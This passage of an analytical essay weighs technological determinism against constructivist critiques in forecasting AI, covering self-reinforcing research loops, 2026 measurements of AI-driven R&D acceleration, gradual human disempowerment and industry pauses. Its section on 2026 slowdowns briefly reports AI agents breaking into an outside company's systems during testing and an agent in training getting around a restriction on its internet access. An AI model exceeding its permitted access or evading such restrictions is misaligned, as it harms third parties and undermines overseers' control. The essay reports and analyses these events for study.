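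Maas is right that a theory becomes untestable if its supporters may discard every awkward case, but how much weight a case deserves depends on the claim being tested. The Incas' cords refute the claim that every large state must develop ordinary writing, but they are not evidence against Heilbroner, who limited his determinism largely to capitalist economies, where firms compete and copy one another.

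Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* concludes that people can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will probably appear eventually "in one way or another". This fits the evidence from separated societies fairly well. However, "eventually" may mean thousands of years, so the conclusion does not help predict what will happen in the next fifty.

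### "The future of AI is already written"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent statement of determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people choose now. They run Mechanize, a company that sells automation, and end the essay by advertising for software engineers. Luke Drago replied to four of their claims in *Technocalvinism*, a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute. He also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to work on behalf of individual users.

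Barnett and colleagues claimed that people had discovered rather than designed the "tech tree", the order in which technologies depend on one another. They cited simultaneous inventions and the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish as evidence. Drago accepted that technologies have prerequisites, but argued that people can still choose which of the possible technologies to develop. He cited the Mesoamerican wheel and the geared astronomical calculator that Greeks built in the second century BC, which nobody matched for well over a thousand years.

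Drago's argument is stronger. Barnett and colleagues describe Gray's telephone as "almost identical" to Bell's, which overlooks the transmitters, and they give only dates for the jet engine. They also cite the Aztecs as evidence of convergence but ignore what the Aztecs lacked. Their evidence supports a rough order of development, but not their claim that certain structures "must emerge at given developmental stages".

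Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can restrict a technology that has substitutes, such as nuclear power, but argue that efforts to prevent one with quick and overwhelming advantages will fail. Their main example is nuclear weapons. They regard human cloning as a poor test of this claim because any competitive advantage would take decades or centuries to appear. Drago replied that governments and investors had deliberately made renewable energy competitive. He also called the claim unfalsifiable, because its supporters can always say that a technology people gave up had no decisive advantage.

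Renewable energy is a good example of people changing when a technology arrives, although Drago exaggerated its share of electricity, which was about a third in 2024, not close to half. But it does not answer the narrower claim, because people developed a substitute rather than giving up something that has none. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair only if nobody identifies the advantage beforehand. Governments did identify the advantage of nuclear weapons beforehand, and the result is mixed. Nobody prevented the invention, but only nine states have the weapons, Sweden abandoned its programme, South Africa dismantled its bombs, and no state has used one in war since 1945.

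The essay predicts that AI that can fully replace human workers will be far more competitive in the long run than AI that assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms. Drago answered that skilled researchers are scarce and could choose to build something else, and that workers threatened with replacement would form a large market for tools that keep them useful. He thought these tools might improve faster because their makers would have more customers.

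Simultaneous inventions are little help here, because nobody has yet built machines that can do every job. The prediction depends on competition selecting the cheaper method, which is a good argument wherever a machine does the whole job as well as a person at lower cost. Drago showed that assistive tools could have an early lead, but not that they would keep it. He relied partly on the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, and agents have improved considerably since then. Barnett and colleagues, however, assume that buyers will want only the finished work and that no government will restrict who or what may do it.

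They also claim that full automation is desirable because it would bring abundance and better medicine. Drago quoted Barnett's earlier estimate of a two-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within a hundred years. Most people would then depend on investments, charity or the state, and Drago doubted that those in power would keep supporting people whose work they no longer needed. Barnett and colleagues expect redistribution to continue. Whether automation is inevitable does not settle which position is right, since people can be right to fear something they cannot prevent.

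Drago also argued that people who really thought automation inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This is unconvincing because they might want it sooner or want to profit from being early. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, but they accept that regulation may delay it, so the date is still open. If Barnett's estimate about wages is even roughly right, a twenty-year delay could determine whether governments have a way to support people before their wages collapse.

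## Self-reinforcing AI development and the constructivist critique of it

Barnett and colleagues expect competition to bring about full automation. Other writers think that AI progress also reinforces itself, because more capable systems produce more research labour, revenue and competitive pressure, which drive further AI development. The table lists the steps in each loop.

| Step | Research | Revenue | Competition |
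|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer trains a more capable model | A developer trains a more capable model | A firm or state adopts a more capable system |
| 2 | Its researchers use the model to write code and run experiments | Customers pay more for it, or investors expect them to | It gains customers or military power, or its rivals expect it to |
| 3 | They find better training methods sooner | The developer buys more chips and data | The rivals adopt similar systems so as not to fall behind |
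| 4 | The same computing power yields a still better model | It trains a still better model | The first adopter has to improve again to keep its lead |

Recursive self-improvement usually refers to the research loop. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it would not follow if improvements became harder and harder to find. Progress might then slow down even if AI did all the research. Progress could also accelerate while people still did much of the work.

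The revenue loop does not require AI to do research. It depends partly on belief, because AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than income from customers. Competition does not improve any model by itself, but it discourages firms and states from leaving the other two loops, as Dafoe's account of rivalry would predict. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this point in June 2026 when it called for a way to pause that several laboratories could verify. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads.

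### How strong a loop has to be

Whether progress in a self-reinforcing loop grows without limit depends on how much further progress each unit produces. If one unit leads to another half unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. If each unit leads to nine tenths of another, the total is ten. In general, if each unit leads to *s* further units and *s* is less than one, the total is 1/(1 − *s*). If *s* is one or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else, such as a shortage of electricity, weakens the loop.

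| Loop strength | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 1,164 | None |

After five rounds, loops of strength 0.9 and 1.1 produce a total of 4.1 and 6.1 units respectively, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. After fifty rounds, the stronger loop has produced more than a hundred times as much as the weaker one.

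A loop with a strength below one multiplies the progress that people get by adding researchers and chips, but progress slows when people stop adding them. If the strength were above one, progress would speed up even without more researchers or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

A loop's strength is the product of the responses at each of its links. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in training methods makes a model 2 per cent more capable on some scale. Each 1 per cent increase in capability adds 0.3 per cent to research effort, and each 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually improves training methods by 0.8 per cent. The loop's strength is 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the response at any link falls to zero, the loop stops, however strong the other links are.

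### The measurements of 2026

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic presented an index of how much of its research and development AI performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and had not reached AL5 for any of it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records.

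The index measures who does the work, not how quickly the work produces better models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement. If Claude took over the easiest quarter of the tasks but researchers still waited just as long for experimental results, progress would hardly change.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also estimated a speed-up, of 1.5 times or more, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document issued with the model in September. The card for Haiku 5.5, another Claude model, gave a figure of about 1.7.

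The newest and most independent measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index of benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason for the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

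These figures are less certain than they appear. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. The company's staff had also tripled in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and more researchers would speed up progress even without AI.

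Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop. They assumed that research inputs and the efficiency of training methods both tripled each year, so that 1 per cent more research made methods about 1 per cent more efficient. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On these assumptions, the loop reaches a strength of one if each extra point on the index makes research 15 per cent more productive.

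Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers' productivity. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. The loop's strength would then be 9/15, or 0.6. A loop of that strength would more than double the progress due to other causes, but it would not sustain itself.

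Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and small changes can reverse the result. People probably overestimate their own productivity gains, which would make the loop weaker. But the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI's effect was growing. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent. The paper also lists an estimate that training methods improve tenfold a year, not threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, and the loop's strength would already exceed one.

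Research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August.

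METR's finding of a doubled pace is consistent with loops of different strengths. A loop of strength one half would eventually double the pace and then hold it there, while a loop stronger than one would double the pace and keep increasing it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, if enough people and machines work in parallel.

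A strong loop may also weaken. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI can make only one of them cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half. Similarly, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that AI agents there spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it was not confident of this.

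AI may also be making only the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the low apples. METR tested six models on a program for training a small language model, which people had already made 33 times faster. Working alone, with up to $10,000 to spend, the models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. METR came to a similar conclusion about Anthropic's research in November, according to a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR's view was that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say which.

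### Gradual disempowerment

A runaway research loop is one way in which people might lose control of AI. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a slower way that requires neither a sudden breakthrough nor a hostile machine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
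2. AI systems will become cheaper or better than people in more and more of these roles, and competition will push institutions to use them.
3. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them, and people lose ways of correcting it, such as going on strike.
4. A loss of influence in one area makes losses elsewhere more likely. For example, the owners of automated firms can buy political influence, and AI-generated culture can make people more willing to accept the change.
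5. Human influence could therefore decline until people can no longer recover it, although nobody intended this.

The second step is Dafoe's mechanism applied to AI. The third is more doubtful, because institutions may serve people for other reasons. Governments that live off oil revenue need their taxpayers less, and many pay little attention to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Laws and elections can evidently keep a government responsive after it stops depending on its people's taxes, at least for several decades. However, Norway still needs its people as workers and officials, so its experience does not show what would happen if AI could replace them in those roles.

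Some early evidence supports the second step. Between early 2025 and 2026, the proportion of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical employees fell from 27 to 9 per cent, although the company hired more technical staff overall. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published *Working with AI*, based on interviews with 58 of its customers. According to Head Topics' summary in Japanese, employees had lost their jobs because of AI at only two of these firms, but about two thirds had reduced hiring because of it and ten had increased hiring. These firms had chosen to buy AI, so they are not typical. Their hiring decisions are also weak evidence of whether institutions are becoming less responsive to people, on which the whole argument depends.

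### Jedlička's critique

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy published a detailed constructivist reply, *Why do we need social singularity*. He criticised Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had described how smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, might accumulate until society collapsed. He called both scenarios "essentially technologically deterministic". He mainly objected that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

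In his view, they leave out how people interpret events. People act on what they believe is happening, so the political effects of redundancies may depend less on whether AI caused them than on whether the public blames AI.

People who share an interpretation can then organise. Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood screenwriters, went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thought workers threatened by AI might organise more effectively than earlier workers did because many of them are highly skilled. He imagined a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy because of it.

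He also expected countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Early decisions, such as whether to let anyone download a model, may lock in further differences. Jedlička therefore doubted Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Individuals may differ too, with some growing attached to AI companions and others resisting systems that seem to limit their freedom.

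These possibilities led him to the idea of a "social singularity", which occurs when the expectation of a technological singularity changes society enough to redirect AI development. A technological singularity is a point at which AI progress becomes explosive, and the social one could occur before any such technology exists. If a prediction of runaway AI led people to prevent it, the prediction would turn out to be false.

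Jedlička identified a real gap, since people who notice that they are losing influence will often try to stop it. But calling the scenario determinist is misleading. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the loss of influence to the incentives of firms and governments, which is a social explanation. They also recommend regulation and international coordination, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed.

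"Gradual Disempowerment" had already answered part of the objection in 2025. As Jedlička acknowledges, the paper considered the possibility of revolution and said that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. A second reply could be that his precedents come from times when institutions needed people. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts. If AI could write acceptable scripts, the same strike would cost the studios much less. The paper predicts this loss of leverage, so past strikes cannot refute it.

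The earlier precedents are mixed. British troops suppressed the Luddites, and textile machinery kept spreading. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the farm labourers' riots Jedlička cites, judged the labourers the most successful of the machine-breakers because farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. Both groups lived in a society that still needed a great deal of manual labour.

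Differences between countries are a harder problem for Kulveit and colleagues. They could reply that countries that keep people in their jobs will fall behind those that automate, but this is true only if automation gives a large and lasting advantage, and a wealthy country might tolerate some inefficiency for a long time. To conclude that disempowerment will be global, they need to show that the pressure to automate is strong enough to overcome such differences.

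The effect of resistance depends on the strength of the loop it opposes. If opposition lowers a loop's strength from 0.9 to 0.8, it halves the total effect, from ten units to five. If it lowers the strength from 1.3 to 1.1, growth slows but still has no limit. Jedlička did not estimate how strong his mechanisms are, so he showed that gradual disempowerment might not happen, but not that it is unlikely. Interpretation can also strengthen a loop, since a government that fears a rival's AI may spend more on its own. Jedlička conceded that expectations can accelerate development, that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order, and that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

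### Slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason to expect people to keep control. It explicitly rejects technological determinism and compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies need time to turn these into reliable products, and organisations need even longer to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

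Evidence from the wider economy mostly supports them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

But the argument applies least to the research loop. An AI company can adopt its own models almost immediately, since its staff understand them, work on computers and rarely need a regulator's permission. Slow diffusion would weaken the revenue loop, though perhaps not until investors lost patience. It would also delay gradual disempowerment and give the opposition that Jedlička expects more time to organise.

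Fast progress inside AI companies may therefore continue alongside slow change outside them. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, such as improving a program whose results a computer can check, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most workplaces even if AI research accelerates sharply, unless the narrow improvements lead to methods that work elsewhere.

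### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

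On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for government regulation and a wider slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace AI safely by themselves. The essay produced one specific commitment, Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

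OpenAI stopped again later that month, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. This time it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models and set no date for resuming. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force and does not require the companies to slow down.

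The pauses are good evidence that people can stop AI development once it is under way. OpenAI halted training twice and gave up a planned release. But both companies acted after their own systems had caused trouble, and each chose the terms of its pause. The August measures delayed training by weeks and did not change its direction.

People who emphasise the loops can point to what Anthropic did while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before during those months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three powerful unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October. This is consistent with Amodei's position, because he had asked the industry to slow down together. It would also be expected from the competition loop, since a company that wants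 everyone to slow down still has a reason to keep going until the others agree.

Local opposition to data centres is better evidence for Jedlička's side. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had abandoned $85 billion worth of projects over three years. The opponents did not need an AI company's consent, and most had no part in designing AI. But developers can often build elsewhere, so the industry lost less computing power than the cancelled projects would have supplied.

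None of these events has been a severe test of competitive pressure. Two weeks is too short for a rival to take many customers from a company that has paused, and OpenAI's second pause came when other companies were also under pressure to slow down. A harder test may come from Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised new safety measures and a report on where Anthropic stands against the policy. If the company agreed with Cotra and slowed down for a year while its rivals continued, its sales and position in the field would show how much a developer loses by holding back.

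## Whether the rejection of determinism weakened later reasoning about AI

Writers who began to analyse self-reinforcing AI development could have started from the older theories of technology that escapes control. Hardly any of them did. A critic of constructivism might blame the rejection of determinism, on an argument with three premises:

1. The older theories held something useful for analysing technology that reinforces itself.
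2. The constructivist turn stopped scholars from developing it.
3. Later writers on AI would have used it if it had been available.

The historian G. Pascal Zachary comes close to this argument in Technology and Society. He quotes Winner's 2001 complaint that constructivist ideas helped historians reconstruct past choices but seemed "distinctly impotent" for the problems of the day. Zachary thinks nothing fundamental has changed since, and wants scholars to return to Winner and try determinist analysis as a thought experiment. But even if constructivism has been of little use, determinism might not have been more useful.

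### What Ellul and Winner had to offer

An account of a mechanism has to identify what drives a process and what would slow it down. Ellul did identify a driver when he claimed that technique augments itself, since he thought each discovery gave inventors more material to combine. But he did not say how much existing techniques must help inventors for progress to be geometric.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In simplified form, the number of new ideas each year is *L* × *A*^*φ*, where *L* is research effort, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and *φ* measures how much that stock helps or hinders further discovery. Suppose the stock is growing by 8 per cent a year and eventually quadruples while effort stays the same.

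| *φ* | New ideas per year, compared with the start | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | 4 per cent a year |
| 1 | 4 times as many | 8 per cent a year |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 16 per cent a year |

If research effort is constant, Ellul's geometric progression requires *φ* to be exactly 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that *φ* is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research effort. Ellul may therefore have described the pace of modern technology fairly well but explained it badly. Winner's restatement was better, because one of its conditions was that organised groups work on every technical field. If those groups keep growing, progress can stay geometric even when *φ* is below 1. But Winner did not say how fast they would have to grow.

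Reverse adaptation is closer to a mechanism when Winner applies it to large organisations. Managers want their organisation to survive, and they can lobby regulators, advertise, or look for a new mission. A researcher can check whether they did. Economists had already described much of this. John Kenneth Galbraith wrote in 1967 about how large firms manage demand for their products, and George Stigler wrote in 1971 about how industries come to control their regulators. Winner added the broader idea that people adjust their aims to the means they have. This idea tells a researcher what to look for, but it is a description rather than a mechanism because Winner did not say when people would refuse to adjust.

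### What continued outside STS

Within STS, the turn probably discouraged work on these ideas, since Dafoe found prominent scholars using the word "determinism" mainly to dismiss claims. The work continued in other fields. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman modelled growth as driven by the recombination of old ideas, the same driver Ellul had proposed. He concluded that possible combinations soon outnumber those that people can develop, so growth is limited by people's capacity to turn ideas into something usable. Brian Arthur argued in a 2009 book that new technologies are combinations of earlier ones.

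Political scientists studied the role of competition between states. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when they fear attack or coercion by other states. They found that, over two centuries, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. This is a better test than most determinists attempted, because it measures competition separately from the spread of the technology. In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe use the economics of general purpose technologies, such as electricity, to examine how AI might change armed forces.

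Even in STS, scholars had some room to develop and publish the older ideas. Hughes developed his theory of momentum while working with Pinch and Bijker. Dafoe published his defence of determinism in 2015 in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, one of the three journals he had searched.

Economists have mostly taken people's aims as given. Their models can show how fast a technology will improve, but usually not whether it will change what its users want. If the constructivist turn interrupted anything that would have helped people reason about AI, it was probably Winner's work on that question.

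### What writers on AI cite

The references in four works on AI give a rough indication of which sources writers on the subject use. In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's 2015 paper, along with Marshall McLuhan and Elizabeth Eisenstein. Critics have often called McLuhan's and Eisenstein's books on the effects of printing determinist. Kulveit and colleagues' economic sources include Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI and inequality. Their closest source to STS is a chapter on algorithms by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie.

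Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, relied more on systems theory than on STS. Her sources include Jay Forrester's *World Dynamics* (1971), which modelled feedback between population, industry and pollution. She also cited Samuel Butler's 1863 newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines". Her STS sources include Helga Nowotny's book on predictive algorithms and a *Social Studies of Science* article on failures in automated trading. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth economists, AI forecasters and the economic historian Joel Mokyr, but nobody from STS.

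None of these three reference lists includes Ellul, Winner, Pinch, Bijker, Hughes, David or Arthur. The fourth work, Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), puts its references in footnotes. The footnotes in its introduction cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a mathematical model of a race to build AI, and histories of penicillin and the Wright brothers.

A missing citation is only weak evidence that an idea is absent. Kasirzadeh received feedback from Forrester, and Cunningham and colleagues received feedback from Jones. Others seem to have reached Winner's ideas independently. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, warned in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", with possibly catastrophic results. Winner had already made much the same point about American schools and multiple-choice tests.

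But some of these writers would apparently have welcomed help. Kulveit and colleagues call for historical research on how past technological transitions reinforced themselves. They suggest drawing on economics, sociology, anthropology and several other fields, but do not mention STS or the history of technology. Hughes's studies of electric power are close to what they ask for.

Dafoe's work offers the clearest case of an idea passing from the determinism debate into writing about AI. His agenda lists "value erosion from competition" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, meaning that each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately values and what it must do to keep its wealth and power. This closely resembles the mechanism he had proposed in 2015. In a 2024 paper, he and two co-authors argued that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not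 it is good for people. Kulveit and colleagues cite that paper too.

When Dafoe developed a determinist mechanism, writers on AI used it. This supports the third premise, but less than it may seem to, because Dafoe was working among the people who later cited him. Bostrom had already warned in 2002 that evolutionary pressures might erode people's core values. The idea would probably have reached the study of AI without Dafoe, but with less attention to the conditions under which competition matters.

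Constructivist ideas also reached the study of AI through personal contacts, and a search of reference lists would miss much of this influence. Miles Brundage wrote his dissertation at Arizona State University on responsible innovation in AI, an approach that asks researchers to consider the social consequences of their work during the research itself. His committee included David Guston and Erik Fisher, who helped develop such methods in STS. Brundage was then working with Dafoe and Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Dafoe's agenda includes thanks to Brundage for his comments.

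### "Determinism" as a label for claims about AI

The rejection of determinism may also have done harm if people now dismiss claims about feedback because they sound determinist. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller calls "technodeterminism" a "term of abuse in STS circles" and defends a moderate version of it. Jedlička misleadingly applied the label to Kulveit and colleagues, but he also gave reasons for doubting their scenario rather than simply dismissing it.

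*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the label more broadly. It compares three texts: a warning about superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with the present harms of AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that each outlook "presents the technology's trajectory as predetermined".

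Their own evidence contradicts this. They report that MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable and thinks people may refuse it. The determinist label does fit MIRI's view of AI's effects, since MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to disempower humanity, whoever builds it. But whether training would produce such a system is a technical question, and calling the answer determinist does not help to settle it.

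Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, objects to the related idea that AI systems are autonomous. He argues that people set the systems' goals from outside, and describes AI as a "human-directed tool necessarily subject to societal governance". He is right that talk of autonomous machines can divert attention from the companies responsible for them. But in writing "necessarily", he assumes what he needs to show. Rehak attributes the crashes caused by high-frequency trading programs to complex randomness or error. Nobody directed those crashes, and neither they nor a loop between competing companies requires a machine with intentions.

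Zachary calls Bernie Sanders's view of AI "wholly deterministic", although Sanders proposes a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the rich to change the outcome. Sanders speaks as if the technology were certain to arrive and transform society, so the label fits his starting point but not his conclusion. Zachary takes the popularity of such views as a reason to study determinism again.

The determinist label fits Barnett and colleagues best, since they say humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever people choose. Keller's reply shows that a critic can accept much of determinism and still reject this claim. He thinks how people make their living largely predicts what kind of society they have. For example, rice needs shared irrigation, while a family can grow wheat by itself. For the same reason, he worries about governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work. But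 he argues that how an outcome comes about matters even if the outcome is inevitable. Britain was bound to lose its empire, in his view, but Canada became independent gradually, while India's independence came with mass displacement and hundreds of thousands of deaths.

Claims about feedback can also be made testable. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and AI development becomes self-amplifying when the number exceeds 1. A sceptic can try to estimate it from the length of development cycles and how well improvements carry over to later models. The pace of progress alone would not settle the dispute, since AI development could become self-amplifying before anyone noticed it speeding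 up.

### What analysts of AI missed

Neglect in the other direction may have done as much harm. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how AI companies' cost of raising money changes as models improve, but they do not explain how investors form their expectations. MacKenzie had studied such questions in supercomputers and chips, and van Lente and Rip had described how a promise becomes a requirement. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a more recent example, a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that this creates a self-reinforcing lock-in, because investments have to earn returns and governments have to keep their promises.

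Expectations could determine whether a loop fades or sustains itself. In a hypothetical example, a 1 per cent gain in capability raises a developer's budget by 0.6 per cent, and the responses at the other links multiply to 1.5. The loop's strength is then 0.9, so it fades. If investors become more excited and the budget rises by 0.8 per cent instead, the strength becomes 1.2 and the loop sustains itself, although the technology has not changed. An estimate made when investors are confident may therefore be wrong a year later.

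Warnings can affect expectations too. Zachary's example is the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and drew attention to German activity. The letter helped start the American programme, even though Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. People who warn that a rival may soon have dangerous AI could encourage the race they fear.

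Cunningham and colleagues also leave resistance out of their equations, although they discuss it separately. They say that political opposition could stop a self-sustaining acceleration "in its tracks". They cite the Trump administration, which had been reluctant to intervene until it reacted to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. In that case, greater capability seems to have increased opposition, a feedback loop that slows development. Equations that leave this loop out will overestimate how long an acceleration can last, unless the opposition is too weak to matter.

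Constructivists would also have asked who decides what counts as an improvement. When METR tested AI agents on a program for training a small language model, the project's maintainer judged whether the agents' changes were good enough to include. Anyone can time how fast the program runs, so the result is not arbitrary, but a stricter or more lenient maintainer would have produced a different estimate of the agents' contribution.

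Cunningham and colleagues rediscovered one constructivist question in an appendix. Recent improvements in AI training methods have mostly helped large models. This might mean that progress needs ever more computing power, or that researchers found methods for large models because companies were paying for large models. If computing power became scarce, researchers might turn to methods that suit smaller models. Analysts therefore need to know how different today's methods could have been to judge whether a limit on computing power would stop AI progress.

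### How much anyone can establish

Nobody can observe what STS would have become without the constructivist turn. The closest evidence comes from the determinists' record before it and the fields it hardly touched. Ellul's book had been out for thirty years when Pinch and Bijker published their first paper on the bicycle, and determinists had done little to provide the empirical studies that Heilbroner found missing in 1967. There is little sign that constructivists cut short a promising research programme.

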